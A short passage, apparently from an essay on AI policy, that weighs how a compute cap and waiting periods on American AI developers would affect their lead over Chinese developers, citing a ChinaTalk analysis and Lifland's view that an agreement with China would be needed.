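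Competition with China adds another uncertain input. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If only American companies adopted the 15 percent cap and it delayed them by a year, they would lose a lead of six to seven months and barely keep one of 13 to 14. Whether they stay ahead depends on how much Chinese progress slows when there are fewer new American models to copy. The article predicts that restrictions of this kind would shrink the lead but not eliminate it, partly because each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so giving up a large share of compute sets developers back less than it seems to.

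A two-month delay from waiting periods would fit within either figure. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any estimate of the American lead, and so expects the United States to need an agreement with China.
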